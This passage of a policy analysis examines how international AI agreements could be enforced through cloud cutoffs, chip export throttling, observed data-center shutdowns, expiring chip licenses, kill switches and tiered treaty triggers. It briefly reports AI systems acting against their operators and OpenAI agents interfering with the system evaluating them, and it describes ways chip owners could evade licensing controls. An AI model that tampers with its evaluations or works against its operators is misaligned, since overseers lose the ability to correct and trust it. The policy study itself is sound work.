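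### Microsoft's two cutoffs in 2025

Microsoft suspended services to two very different customers in 2025. Neither case involved AI training, but both show what happens when a provider cuts off a customer in another country.

On 18 July 2025, the European Union sanctioned Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner about 49% owned by the Russian oil company Rosneft. A few days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email, Teams messaging and other services, and Nayara complained that it could not reach its own data. Nayara petitioned the High Court in Delhi, and Microsoft restored the services about a week after suspending them.

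The facts behind this cutoff were hardly in doubt, since Rosneft's stake and the sanctions listing were both public. The two companies disputed Microsoft's authority to act. Nayara argued that Microsoft had applied European law to an Indian company on its own initiative, although neither American nor Indian law required it. A provider can have conclusive evidence and still lack a clear right to act. An AI agreement should specify whose order a cloud company must follow, because otherwise the company will follow whichever government it fears most.

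Nayara moved its email to Rediff, an Indian provider, rather than wait for the pause to end. A week without service was enough to make it look for a supplier that a foreign government could not reach. China responded to the H20 restriction in the same way on a larger scale.

In the other case, Microsoft clearly had the authority to act, but the evidence was unclear. On 6 August 2025 the Guardian, working with the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972 and the Hebrew outlet Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of huge numbers of Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft's terms of service forbid mass surveillance of civilians. In May, the company had said that a review found no evidence that the Israeli military used its technology to harm people in Gaza. After the Guardian's report, Microsoft ordered another review, and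 on 25 September its president, Brad Smith, announced that it had disabled certain storage and AI services for a unit of Israel's defense ministry.

Microsoft did not read the unit's files because it had promised customers not to. Its reviewers instead looked at the company's own records, including accounts, internal documents and messages. These supported parts of the Guardian's report, such as the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. This evidence was enough for a limited cutoff, and the ministry kept its other Microsoft services, including cybersecurity. A verifier of AI training could expect similar evidence from a cloud provider, which knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long but may not know what the chips compute.

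Less encouragingly, the cutoff came 50 days after the report, almost as long as the 58 days that the example data center would need. The customer also had warning. According to the Guardian, the unit moved its data out of the Dutch data center within days of the first report, and intelligence sources said that it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. If the files had been checkpoints from a forbidden training run, the unit could have continued the run elsewhere before Microsoft finished its review. A provider that wants to preserve the evidence and the option of a pause should suspend the customer's large file exports before investigating. That would inconvenience an innocent customer far less than a full cutoff. Other providers would have to refuse the same work in the meantime, so a cloud pause needs agreement among competitors as well as among states.

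### Throttling trade to obtain an agreement

The same levers could help bring about an agreement. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib (2026) propose what they call trade throttling. They wrote in October, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower development. They argue that China will not accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so the United States should be ready to threaten trade throttling to encourage a deal that binds both countries.

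Threatening to halt chip shipments and pause cloud access as a way to bargain for an agreement requires no evidence of a violation, because there is no agreement to violate yet. As evidence that the pressure would be substantial, advocates can cite Rhodium Group's projection that the American advantage in computing over China would grow from sixfold to twelvefold in 2027 if Washington closed off smuggling and unregulated remote access and withdrew the H200 licenses.

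How long the pressure would last depends partly on how quickly China's own chip production grows. Under the same strict controls, Rhodium Group estimates that the American advantage in 2030 would be seventeenfold if that production grows slowly, but only fivefold if it grows quickly. Much of the disagreement about export controls is over which outcome is likelier and whether the controls themselves affect it. Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia until November, argued that tighter controls would speed up China's move to self-reliance. Supporters of tight controls, including Anthropic, reply that the United States' lead in computing is decisive for only a limited time. The H20 episode offers some support for Huang's concern, but it does not show that Chinese chips can fill the gap.

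Throttling trade to get a deal could also make the deal harder to enforce. If the United States has already cut trade as far as it can, it has nothing left to withhold when it later suspects a violation. It would have to restore the flow once China signed, which would reward China for joining and give the verifier something to reduce again. One advantage of throttling is that suppliers can do it partially. An agreement might, for instance, delay a quarter of deliveries when a state leaves a mismatch unexplained and all of them when a credible witness confirms it. But if Washington had already used the same measure as a bargaining tactic, Beijing might not believe that the next reduction was really about the evidence.

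### How nuclear suppliers decide to suspend transfers

Nuclear exporters have written rules for when suspicion justifies halting exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, now 48 governments, coordinates exports of nuclear material and equipment. Its members founded it after India tested a nuclear device in 1974 using plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. Canada suspended its nuclear assistance within days, but the reactor was already in India and kept operating until 2010. India also learned to build power reactors without Canadian help, so the suspension did not preserve Canada's influence over India's later nuclear work.

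The group's guidelines, which its members strengthened in 2005, match the response to the state of the evidence:

- If a supplier *believes* that a recipient has broken its undertakings, the suppliers should consult promptly to establish what happened. Until they finish, none of them should do anything that would undermine a measure the others might take.
- If the IAEA *reports* a serious breach of safeguards, suppliers should consider suspending transfers of the most sensitive items while the agency investigates.
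- If the IAEA's board *finds* noncompliance, or decides that the agency cannot verify that no material has been diverted, the members support suspension and meet within a month to agree on a response.

The middle rule comes closest to what advocates of reversible measures want for AI. It allows a halt during an investigation, before any formal finding, and bases the halt on an inspectorate's report rather than one government's suspicion. The board's inability to verify is also grounds for suspension, so a recipient can't avoid suspension by keeping inspectors out.

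The weakness of the guidelines is that they are not a treaty, so each government decides for itself whether to follow them. Russia continued to build Iran's power reactor at Bushehr after the board's finding of noncompliance in September 2005, and delivered the first fuel in December 2007. Russia had a defensible reason, since the Security Council's sanctions exempted reactors of that type, but the case shows how much room a supplier with a valuable contract can find to keep supplying. Chip shipments would be easier to halt in one respect, because a few companies in a few countries control the supply, but harder to halt in time. A month is a short time in which to convene dozens of governments over a reactor that takes years to build, but a 58-day training run would be half finished before they met.

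## Powering down data centers and disabling chips remotely

Halting shipments or pausing cloud access would not affect the 20,000 chips in the example. The inspected state could switch them off itself while the verifier watches, which needs no new technology but does require the state's cooperation. Alternatively, manufacturers could design chips that stop working unless someone outside the country keeps approving them. This could work even if the owner refuses to cooperate, but so far it is mostly a proposal.

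### Switching off under observation

To power down a data center, the operator disconnects it from the grid and its backup generators. The verifier can confirm most of this from outside. Scher and Thiergart suggest measuring the site's power draw, finding out what generators it has, and perhaps taking thermal images.

Cutting power to a whole building also stops any other computers inside, such as those that keep a bank's accounts. The operator could unplug only the AI servers, but then the verifier would probably need cameras or inspectors in the building. Their checks can be crude because AI chips need racks, cooling and network equipment to run. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips stacked on a table are plainly not running. In its draft, MIRI asks states to avoid housing AI chips with unrelated computers, which would make a shutdown less disruptive and easier to check.

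The verifier also has to decide how much remaining electricity use to tolerate. If the site still draws 1 megawatt for lighting, security systems and other computers, that is enough to run about 1,000 hidden H100-equivalents, by the ratio used earlier. They would need more than three years to perform 10^26 operations, but only about 12 days to perform 10^24. A power meter may therefore be enough to enforce a 10^26 limit, but under MIRI's 10^24 limit someone has to inspect the chips.

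A meter also wouldn't show that the operator had carried idle chips out of the building and installed them elsewhere. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest pointing cameras at the chips, and they expect inspectors would want to install their own cameras.

Scher and colleagues would require a site to power down, with continual checks, whenever the verifier could not otherwise determine what its chips were doing. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a complete shutdown reliable even when every other check leaves doubt, because the operator of a monitored site can cut the power to all its chips from one point.

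### Restarting the site and the cost of idle chips

Restarting a large data center takes some care. When Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, thousands of chips sped up or slowed down together, and the site's power use instantly rose or fell by tens of megawatts. Turning on 20,000 chips at once could cause a similar jump, so the operator would probably bring the servers back in groups after starting the cooling. It would then have to replace failed parts and reload its customers' models. Inspectors might also want to compare the chips' serial numbers with a list made before the shutdown.

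At the rental price of $2 per chip-hour used earlier, the idle site loses $960,000 a day, so a restart that took two days would add nearly $2 million to the loss. Rental prices change quickly, and each extra dollar per chip-hour adds $480,000 to the daily loss.

A state that uses the chips for its own work loses no rent when they are shut down, but the chips still lose value as they age. Scher and colleagues put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or roughly $31,000 each, somewhat above the $25,000 assumed earlier. At that price, 20,000 chips cost $625 million. If they are useful for four years, they lose about $430,000 in value every day, whether or not they run. For an owner that rents out its chips, the lost rent already includes this loss, because the rent pays for the chips. Shutting down a 20-megawatt site saves only about $38,000 a day in electricity, at an assumed $80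 per megawatt-hour.

The operator may not have to shut down the whole site. In *AI Kill Switches*, an analysis from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) note that an operator can disconnect a single chip or an entire data center, and that broader shutdowns tend to cause more collateral damage. If inspectors traced the surplus electricity to one hall with 2,000 chips, disconnecting that hall would cost the owner $96,000 a day, a tenth of the cost of closing the site.

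### From a shutdown command to an expiring license

If the state refuses to power down, the verifier would need its own way to stop the chips. The obvious design is a chip that shuts down when it receives an authentic command, but the owner can defeat this by keeping the command from reaching it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) explains that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to chips that are in an unknown place, behind shielding and disconnected from the internet.

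An expiring license solves this problem because the chip works only until its license expires, and the verifier can stop it by not issuing another. An owner who cuts the connection also stops receiving new licenses. Researchers call this offline licensing because the chip can check a license without a network connection.

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a version that manufacturers could add to existing chips by updating their firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware. It works as follows:

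1. The regulator writes a small file that names one chip, gives the license a number and states how many clock cycles the chip may run. It signs the file with a private key, a secret code that produces signatures others can check but not forge.
2. When the chip starts up, or when its last allowance runs out, it looks for an unused license. It checks that the license names this chip, that the license number is higher than any it has used before, that the allowance is a sensible number and that the signature is genuine.
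3. If the license passes, the chip permanently records the number, so that nobody can use the same license twice, and adds the allowance to an internal meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and asks for another license.

Petrie's sample license allows 10^15 clock cycles. It would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles per second, a typical speed for such a chip.

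The owner might try to load older firmware that doesn't require licenses. Many chips already reject firmware that the manufacturer hasn't signed, and can also reject outdated versions. According to Nvidia's documentation, the H100 does both. But an owner with the right equipment could still tamper with the hardware, and a method that works on one chip might work on every chip of the same model.

Petrie's later design would make such tampering much harder by building thousands of small security blocks into each chip. Each block controls a simple but essential function, such as addition or data routing, and disables it when the block's own allowance runs out. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would use only about 0.5% of the transistors on an H100.

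Each block also generates a random number and accepts only a license made for that number, so the owner can't reuse an old license. The allowance returns to zero whenever the chip loses power. A site that had powered down for an inspection would therefore need new licenses before it could restart, and the verifier could confirm at that point that all the chips were still there.

### When doing nothing stops the chips

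Withholding a license has no effect until the current one expires. In a week, the 20,000 chips can perform about 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is 12% of a limit of 10^26 but 12 times MIRI's limit. To keep the site from exceeding MIRI's limit on one license, the verifier would have to issue licenses lasting less than 14 hours.

If licenses are very short, however, a broken cable or a failed server at the verifier's office could stop data centers that nobody suspects of a violation. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, to allow time to restore communication, and suggests satellite links or even hand-carried storage devices as a backup. It is easy to choose how long licenses should last under a loose limit, but under a strict one they can't be both short enough to prevent a violation and long enough to survive an ordinary breakdown.

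Owners could also save licenses for later. Under the firmware design, a site that had stored nine weekly licenses could finish a 58-day run after the verifier stopped issuing them. Petrie proposes requiring proof from each chip that it has used its earlier licenses before it gets more.

Expiring licenses also weaken the protection of an evidentiary threshold. An agreement can require evidence before the verifier orders a shutdown, but if chips stop whenever their licenses aren't renewed, a strike, a budget dispute or an unrelated quarrel that interrupts renewals would stop them without any evidence. An agreement could avoid this by requiring automatic renewal for every declared chip and allowing an interruption only when the evidence meets the threshold. Petrie's 2024 paper mentions a suitable arrangement, in which the regulator immediately signs requests from chips it has already authorized.

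### Who has to sign

Baker and colleagues recommend caution with verification tools that can also enforce the rules, and suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. Cryptography makes this possible, and Petrie suggests that a chip could require signatures from several regulators, or from a fraction of them, such as two thirds.

A signature on a license is an approval to keep the chips running, so parties that want to make the chips hard to stop have to consider how many key-holders must refuse to sign. If a license needs signatures from k of the n key-holders, any n − k + 1 of them can stop the chips.

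| Key-holders | Signatures needed for a license | Refusals that stop the chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 |

Requiring everyone's signature may sound like the most cautious rule, but it lets any one party shut down the chips alone.

To solve this problem, the United States and China would need other key-holders whom both trusted. If a license needed both governments' signatures, either could stop all the other's chips by not signing. If it needed only one, each could keep licensing its own chips indefinitely. If it needed signatures from three of five key-holders, an accuser would have to persuade two others not to sign to stop the chips, and the inspected state would need two others to sign to keep them running.

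More key-holders also make it harder for a thief to collect enough keys to issue false licenses. However, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) finds that no prototype of this kind of shared control exists, and lists open questions such as who would choose the signatories and what should happen when one does not respond.

### Which shutdowns can be undone

The effects of an expired chip license are easy to reverse. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that shut down or slow down when their license expires and return to full use with a new one. The operator can also anticipate the expiry and save a checkpoint first, whereas a sudden shutdown command could destroy hours of unsaved work.

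Slowing the chips down would be gentler than stopping them. Ansari describes a proposal from RAND, an American research organization, in which unlicensed chips drop to 1% of normal performance. The operator could still test the hardware and perhaps recover stored data. At that speed, the 20,000 chips would do the work of 200 and need about 16 years to perform 10^26 operations. But they would reach MIRI's limit in 58 days, so keeping them under it for longer would require stopping them completely.

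Some designs burn a chip's fuses when they detect tampering. This deters attackers, since every failed attempt destroys a chip, but a faulty sensor or a technician who opens the wrong panel could also destroy hardware worth $31,000. Petrie's firmware design is milder. If a chip's meters disagree, it discards what remains of its license, and an honest owner only has to request another. Burning fuses automatically is in effect an irreversible measure imposed without anyone weighing the evidence, so negotiators who want a reversible system should prefer the milder response, even though it gives attackers more chances.

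The worst accident would be losing the signing keys. If every copy were lost, nobody could issue licenses again, and all the chips that depended on them would stop working permanently. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, but each extra copy must also be guarded.

### State of development

The best-known estimate of how long this technology would take to develop comes from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report by Aarne, Fist and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. According to its summary, leading firms could achieve adequate hardware security in 18 months to four years. Scher and colleagues cite a longer estimate from the full report, two to five years, for chips that must resist secret tampering by a capable government that would face serious consequences if caught. That case matters most for an agreement between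 rivals. Less secure versions might take only months.

In late 2025, Scher and colleagues knew of no significant progress since that report and thought two to five more years was still the most relevant estimate for a secure design, which would mean having one between late 2027 and late 2030. Manufacturers would then have to build the chips and customers would have to replace their old ones, which Ansari, citing the same report, expects to take another four years. Scher and colleagues think technicians could instead retrofit existing chips in one to two years if the authorities already knew where the chips were.

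Companies have built some of the parts needed to disable chips remotely. Outsiders can verify which firmware an H100 is running, and Intel has sold processors with features that customers pay to unlock. But neither product was designed to resist a government that has the chip in its own laboratory. Petrie estimated in 2024 that a simple firmware version would take about three months to develop and a sturdier one about six months, and that manufacturers could deploy it within a year. Two years later, Ansari still classed hardware off-switches and remote disablement as needing research and development, a category for plausible ideas without working prototypes.

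Researchers have also lowered their ambitions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes an early vision of a device that would enforce an agreed set of rules entirely by itself, without any authority having to know who owned it or where it was. It concludes that key parts of this vision are probably infeasible, both technically and politically, at least in the first versions.

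Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) still described the CNAS design as a proposal in September. Axios did find an "Agent Kill Switch" on the market, sold by Salesforce's MuleSoft, which blocks the passwords and other credentials an AI agent needs to work. It can stop a misbehaving program, but it would not prevent owners from training a model on their own chips.

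Several draft agreements nevertheless rely on such technology. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, four include kill switches and three include firmware-based licensing. One of these, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025), combines licensing with chip registers and export controls to create a "Compute Pause Button". The paper acknowledges that some of its mechanisms, particularly those that require hardware changes, are not ready to deploy. An agreement signed in the next year or two would have to rely on observed power-downs instead.

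### Could outsiders switch off the chips?

Nvidia makes the chips that would most need a remote kill switch, and it opposes adding one. In *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* (August 2025), its chief security officer, David Reber Jr., writes that the company's chips have no kill switches and should not have any. He calls such controls "a gift to hackers and hostile actors" and warns that they create a single point of failure. He lists medical scanners and air-traffic radar among the systems that use Nvidia's chips.

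Reber's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the US National Security Agency introduced in 1993. The chip had a back door that let the government read the messages it encrypted. Security researchers found fundamental flaws, and the back door made users trust the system less.

Supporters of licensing can answer part of this. CNAS would apply the mechanism mainly to specialized data-center chips, which would leave out most scanners and radar systems. Owners would know about the license, and the regulator would not need access to their data. An expiring license is also harder for hackers to exploit than a shutdown command, because there is no "off" message to forge. To stop the chips, they would have to block renewals until the current licenses expired, and the owner would have that time to get new ones another way.

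Reber's warning about a single point of failure is harder to answer. Thousands of security blocks protect against an attacker who wants to run a chip without permission, but they don't protect an honest owner against a mistake that all the blocks share. Shared cryptography carries a similar risk. Ansari notes that if a method built into hardware becomes insecure, the only remedy is to replace the hardware. Petrie would therefore mix several kinds of block in each chip, including some that could withstand attack by a quantum computer. This makes unauthorized use even harder, but if every kind must approve before the chip works, it also adds ways for an authorized chip to fail. Engineers would need to test these designs for false shutdowns as thoroughly as for break-ins.

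Nvidia also has a commercial reason to reassure foreign buyers, though this does not make its technical points wrong. But it could gain commercially from secure licensing too. Petrie and CNAS both suggest that governments could allow chips with secure licensing into markets that export controls would otherwise close.

### Would states buy chips that others can stop?

Reber's statement came days after the Chinese regulator summoned Nvidia over possible back doors in the H20, which the company denied, according to Fortune (2025). The regulator attributed the claim that the chips can be shut down remotely to unnamed American AI experts, in a statement that Schneier (2025) reproduces in part in *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*.

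Beijing objected to a switch that it only suspected, so it would presumably object more strongly to a declared one under American control. The Center for Data Innovation's *U.S. Policymakers Should Reject Kill Switches for AI* (2024) made this objection before the H20 dispute, adding that American policymakers would be outraged if foreign governments tried the same with products used in the United States. Ansari considers political resistance, rather than any technical problem, the main obstacle to remote disablement.

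According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, the proposed US Chip Security Act could lead to mandatory anti-tamper features or functions that slow chips down. If the United States first imposed those features through its own export controls, China might refuse to accept similar ones later in a treaty.

A shared switch would instead bind both governments, because American data centers would also need licenses and China would hold one of the keys. Each government would have to be sure that the other had not hidden a second switch in the design. Petrie proposes auditing the design and then taking apart and photographing a random sample of finished chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) suggests that rivals may have to jointly develop the physical protection against tampering, because it is much harder to formally verify than other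 parts of the system.

Even then, a government might worry that the other key-holders would stop its chips at the start of a conflict, and that worry could give it a motive to strike first. States with their own chip industries would have the least reason to accept that risk. States are therefore most likely to accept remote disablement for chips they could not get any other way.

### Chips outside the system

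Withholding a license can only stop a chip that is built to require one. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* warns that a state could stockpile ordinary chips while they are still legal, or secretly manufacture powerful chips without the mechanism. Firmware updates could bring some older chips into the system, but their owners would have to install the updates.

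Even a small gap can matter. If China has 1.12 million frontier AI chips, as estimated, a licensing system that covered 98% of them would still miss about 22,000, more than the example data center contains. A state planning a violation would naturally use the chips the system missed.

Licensing would still help with chips that leave the system after joining it. If inspectors found that 2,000 licensed chips were missing from a declared site, the verifier could refuse to renew their licenses without knowing where the chips were. A power-down would require finding the building first. For older chips at declared sites, the verifier would need a power-down or an external monitoring device.

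### The kill-switch debate of late 2026

After a series of incidents in the summer of 2026 in which AI systems acted against their operators' wishes, American politicians proposed laws that would require a kill switch, or a way to interrupt a dangerous system. California's governor issued an executive order on the subject in September. These measures concern domestic emergencies, but they raise some of the same questions as an international agreement.

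Frazier and Klaassen (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that it is still unclear who would operate a shutdown switch, what it would shut off and when its use would be justified. Feldgoise and colleagues propose that officials ask where an incident is coming from, what the least disruptive way to stop it is, who controls that measure and how to check that it worked.

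For the data center with the unexplained power readings, the first of these questions may be unanswerable when the alarm comes, because nobody yet knows whether a forbidden run is under way or which hall it would be in. The operator controls the power supply and the key-holders control the licenses, so the agreement would have to specify whom the verifier should approach first. Checking the result would be comparatively easy, since the meter that triggered the alarm would also show that the chips had stopped.

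## Tiered triggers in draft AI agreements and earlier treaties

A verifier that can ask questions, send inspectors, hold back chips or switch off a data center needs rules for choosing among these responses. Under tiered triggers, responses that are harder to undo require stronger evidence. A complete set of rules would specify what evidence each response requires, who decides and by when. No draft AI agreement has a complete set, but several contain parts of one, and older arms control treaties contain others.

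### Five steps for ambiguous findings

The closest existing scheme is a short passage in an appendix by Baker and colleagues. It lists five responses to findings that neither clear the inspected state nor prove a violation, from the least to the most escalatory:

1. *Request for clarification.* The verifier asks the inspected state to explain what it has found.
2. *Focused investigation.* The verifier applies its usual methods more intensively to the suspicious site, for example by rerunning a larger sample of its logged work or interviewing more of its staff.
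3. *More intrusive verification.* Automated compliance tests would ideally report only yes or no, so that they reveal few secrets. At this step they report more, and people begin to check the state's declarations directly. The first to do so are the state's own employees, and the last resort is for the verifier to read the code.
4. *Precautionary pause.* In extreme cases, the verifier demands that the state switch off some or all of its computing clusters during the investigation.
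5. *Partial penalty.* The enforcing states impose part of a penalty, or impose a penalty with some probability.

The second step resembles what the IAEA does when a nuclear facility's records are inconsistent. Its inspectors may have the whole inventory re-established, which is slow and expensive. Baker and colleagues see the expense as an advantage because operators will keep better records to avoid it.

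The scheme does not assign an evidentiary threshold or a time limit to any of the five steps. It lets the verifier become more intrusive "if needed" and demand a pause "in extreme cases", but it does not define either phrase by a probability, an indicator or a missed deadline. Two governments could accept all five steps and still disagree about whether a 25% suspicion justifies a letter or a shutdown.

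The fifth step also departs from the principle of reserving punishment for firm findings. Baker and colleagues include it to deter a state from carrying out a large violation as a series of small, ambiguous ones. Suppose the verifier investigates ten incidents and ends up 30% sure of a violation in each. No single case would justify punishment. But if the incidents are independent, the probability that all ten are innocent is 0.7^10, or about 3%. The verifier can therefore be about 97% sure that the state cheated at least once, even if it can't tell which incidents were violations.

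An agreement could deal with this by letting the verifier bring all ten incidents as a single charge, so that a state is not punished for each suspicion. The verifier would first have to rule out a shared innocent cause, since one secret but permitted military project could explain all ten.

### When MIRI's draft switches chips off

The agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted for MIRI in November 2025 is much more specific. A technical body coordinates monitoring under an Executive Council whose only initial members are the United States and China. The Council acts only by consensus, and either member can veto the technical body's decisions.

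Article VII requires operators to power off AI hardware whenever the technical body judges that its methods "cannot provide sufficient assurance" that nobody is using the hardware for prohibited work. A site can therefore be shut down because the available methods are too poor to clear it, even if nothing about it looks suspicious. In effect, the inspected state bears the burden of proof.

The draft doesn't specify how much assurance is sufficient. If the threshold were 95% confidence, a 5% suspicion would be enough to shut down a data center. The site with the unexplained power readings, where the suspicion is 25%, would be shut down. Many sites with normal readings might also be shut down in the agreement's first years, because Scher and colleagues expect that, until remote monitoring matures, chips will have to be either continuously monitored on-site or shut off.

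Under Article IV, the United States and China can each block the other's medium-sized training runs without any evidence. A run between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP needs written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and either government's inspectors may refuse. Another version of the draft, If Anyone Builds It's *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, lets the run go ahead by default if the international agency does not respond within 30 days, although the agency can extend that period.

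### Inspections, replies and sanctions

Six of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare include challenge inspections, which are visits to suspected sites at another state's request. Under MIRI's Article X, an inspection needs "credible information" about dangerous AI activities and the Council's consensus. The inspected state must then open the site within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials from another party may search people and vehicles leaving it. Each country can face at most 20 inspections a year. Declared data centers are already under continuous monitoring and would seldom use up this quota, so it mainly limits searches for hidden ones.

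The consensus rule is a serious weakness. Even if China had credible information about a secret American cluster, an inspection would need Washington's consent. In the version from *If Anyone Builds It*, the council has 15 members and approves inspections by majority vote, so neither power could block one alone. But the United States and China might not join an agreement under which other states could vote to inspect them. In both versions, the inspected state also has to approve the inspectors, which gives it another chance to delay.

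Under Article XI, which covers disputes, a state that receives a complaint must acknowledge it within 36 hours and provide an explanation within 5 days. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which served as a model, allows 10 days for a reply. Scher and colleagues chose the shorter deadlines in the hope that governments would wait for a ruling before acting on their own. But even these deadlines are long relative to MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP. The 20,000 chips in the example could perform 2.6 times that many operations in 36 hours and 8.6 times in 5 days. The Council has no deadline for reaching a decision.

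If the Council determines that a state has violated the agreement, it can require more monitoring, make the state give up hardware, call for sanctions or recommend the use of force. This decision again requires consensus, so neither the United States nor China could face any of these penalties unless it voted for them.

### A lower threshold for force than for sanctions

Article XII authorizes what the draft calls protective actions, which include cyberattacks, seizing chips and military strikes on AI hardware. Any party may take them if there is "credible evidence" that someone is working toward superintelligence in violation of the agreement, or is about to. Under Article II, the parties must assume that any unauthorized training run above the limit is aimed at superintelligence. Credible evidence of such a run would therefore be enough to permit these actions, whatever the model was for.

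| Response | Evidence required | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Powering off chips (Article VII) | Too little assurance of compliance | Technical body, unless the US or China vetoes it |
| Challenge inspection (Article X) | Credible information | US and China together |
| Sanctions or loss of hardware (Article XI) | A determined violation | US and China together |
| Protective actions, including military ones (Article XII) | Credible evidence | Any party alone |

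The draft sets a lower evidentiary threshold for states acting alone than for states acting together. Read literally, it lets one state bomb a data center on weaker evidence than the Council needs to call for sanctions against the data center's owner. The contrast is slightly less stark in practice because governments may also impose trade restrictions on their own, and Article XII lists these among the measures to try first.

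The veto makes this worse. If the United States vetoes an order to power off an American site, it can also block an inspection and a finding of violation. China can then take only unilateral steps, which range from trade restrictions to force.

Scher and colleagues set the threshold low because they believe that superintelligence could cause human extinction, so the harm from missing a violation would be enormous. But even very high stakes do not justify force on slight evidence when a milder measure would work almost as well. Suppose a strike would prevent 1,000 units of harm if the state were cheating and cause 200 if it were innocent. The strike would be better than doing nothing once the probability of cheating exceeded about 17%. Now suppose that switching off the site would prevent 990 units of harm if the state were cheating and cause only 2 if it were innocent. The strike would then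 be better than the shutdown only if the probability of cheating exceeded about 95%.

Article XII partly takes account of this. It calls protective actions a last resort and requires them to be necessary and proportionate. Other measures should come first, except in "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". A suspected training run is nearly always time-sensitive. If a site can reach the limit in 14 hours, there is no time for visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The exception could therefore cover most cases where a government would consider a strike.

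The review clause is a weaker safeguard. The Council examines each protective action and can penalize a state that acted without good reason. However, the review comes after the strike and requires consensus, so the United States or China could block a finding against itself. The clause might still restrain other countries. Article XII also requires a public statement of the targets and the conditions for stopping, which would make a pretext easier to spot.

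The strongest defense of the article is that powerful states will use force against a threat they consider existential, regardless of what a treaty permits. Scher and colleagues argue that stating the conditions openly strengthens deterrence and makes it possible to add limits on misuse. This is a fair argument for regulating force, but not for such a low threshold. The draft could instead allow a strike only after the inspected state had refused an order to power down or admit inspectors. A refusal is easy to establish and is itself evidence. In the earlier calculation, a refused inspection raised the suspicion created by a power mismatch from 25% to 77%. The requirement would also give an innocent state a way to avoid attack, provided the order did not depend on that state's own vote.

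### Triggers based on danger

Most of the triggers in MIRI's draft concern compliance, but Article IV also lets the technical body pause even an approved training run if monitoring reveals worrying capabilities or behavior. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, would make signs of danger the main trigger. Shlomit Wagman formerly chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets international standards against money laundering. Wagman proposes that the two governments agree in advance on warning indicators, such as AI systems doing much more AI research by themselves, increasingly sophisticated attempts to manipulate safety tests, or an unusual rise in chip use. If the indicators showed that a dangerous capability was approaching faster than safeguards could keep up, specified steps in development would slow or pause.

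This removes the need to accuse anyone. A pause could apply to a company that had followed every rule, or to both countries at once, so that neither would fall behind the other. A false alarm would still cause delay, but it would not give an innocent state a reputation for cheating.

The indicators are hard to turn into measurements. Chip use may rise because a product has become popular. Other indicators depend on facts that only the developer knows, such as how much of its research AI performs, and a developer that expects to be paused has a reason to report a low figure. Negotiators would also have to choose a starting point. Wagman cites an incident earlier in 2026 in which OpenAI agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If that counts as an attempt to manipulate a safety test, one of the indicators may already be present.

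Wagman's earlier article, *I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing* (2026), concentrates on consequences. It rejects nuclear arms control as a model for AI because private companies develop AI on commercial infrastructure that is already spread around the world, and it treats finance as a closer match. Under its proposal, panels of public and private experts would judge companies and states by their results. Those that complied would gain market access and cooperation, while those that did not would face escalating costs.

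The FATF system is tiered, but its tiers depend on a state's general record. FATF reviews of a country can take more than a year. A similar panel could judge whether a government supervises its AI companies properly, but it could hardly decide within 58 days whether one data center was training a forbidden model. The panel's ratings could still help the verifier by supplying a starting probability for Bayes' rule, since rival governments would otherwise disagree about what that probability should be.

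*Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a contract among AI companies, with an automatic consequence for any that crosses an agreed line. The contract would take effect only once a set number of companies had signed, so that the first to join would not be bound alone. The paper acknowledges that a company required to stop could instead withdraw, restructure or move its work to another jurisdiction. A state has fewer such options, but it can also leave an agreement, so a trigger is useful only if its consequence takes effect before the state withdraws.

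### Voting on a response

The most familiar way to trigger a response is by vote. The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, would let 30 of the 51 members of its Executive Council approve an on-site inspection, and would give the council 96 hours to decide. Voting lets members weigh the evidence along with everything else they know, but it also lets them protect an ally or delay a decision that would annoy a trading partner.

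The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran tried to limit delays to inspections. If Iran and the IAEA could not agree on access to a suspicious site within 14 days, a commission of the deal's eight participants had 7 days to advise on a solution, and Iran then had 3 days to carry it out. Five votes were enough, so Iran, Russia and China could not block access together. The process could take 24 days. That delay is reasonable for uranium, which leaves traces, but the data center in the example could complete about two fifths of its forbidden run in that time.

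### Goldschmidt's automatic steps

An automatic rule sets the response to an event in advance, so that nobody has to make a new decision when the event occurs. Pierre Goldschmidt, who led the IAEA's safeguards department from 1999 to 2005, proposed such a rule for nuclear cases after leaving the agency. The Security Council would adopt a binding resolution in advance, without naming any country. If the IAEA later found a state in noncompliance, the state would have to give inspectors wider access than usual and suspend enrichment and other sensitive work until the agency could resolve its doubts.

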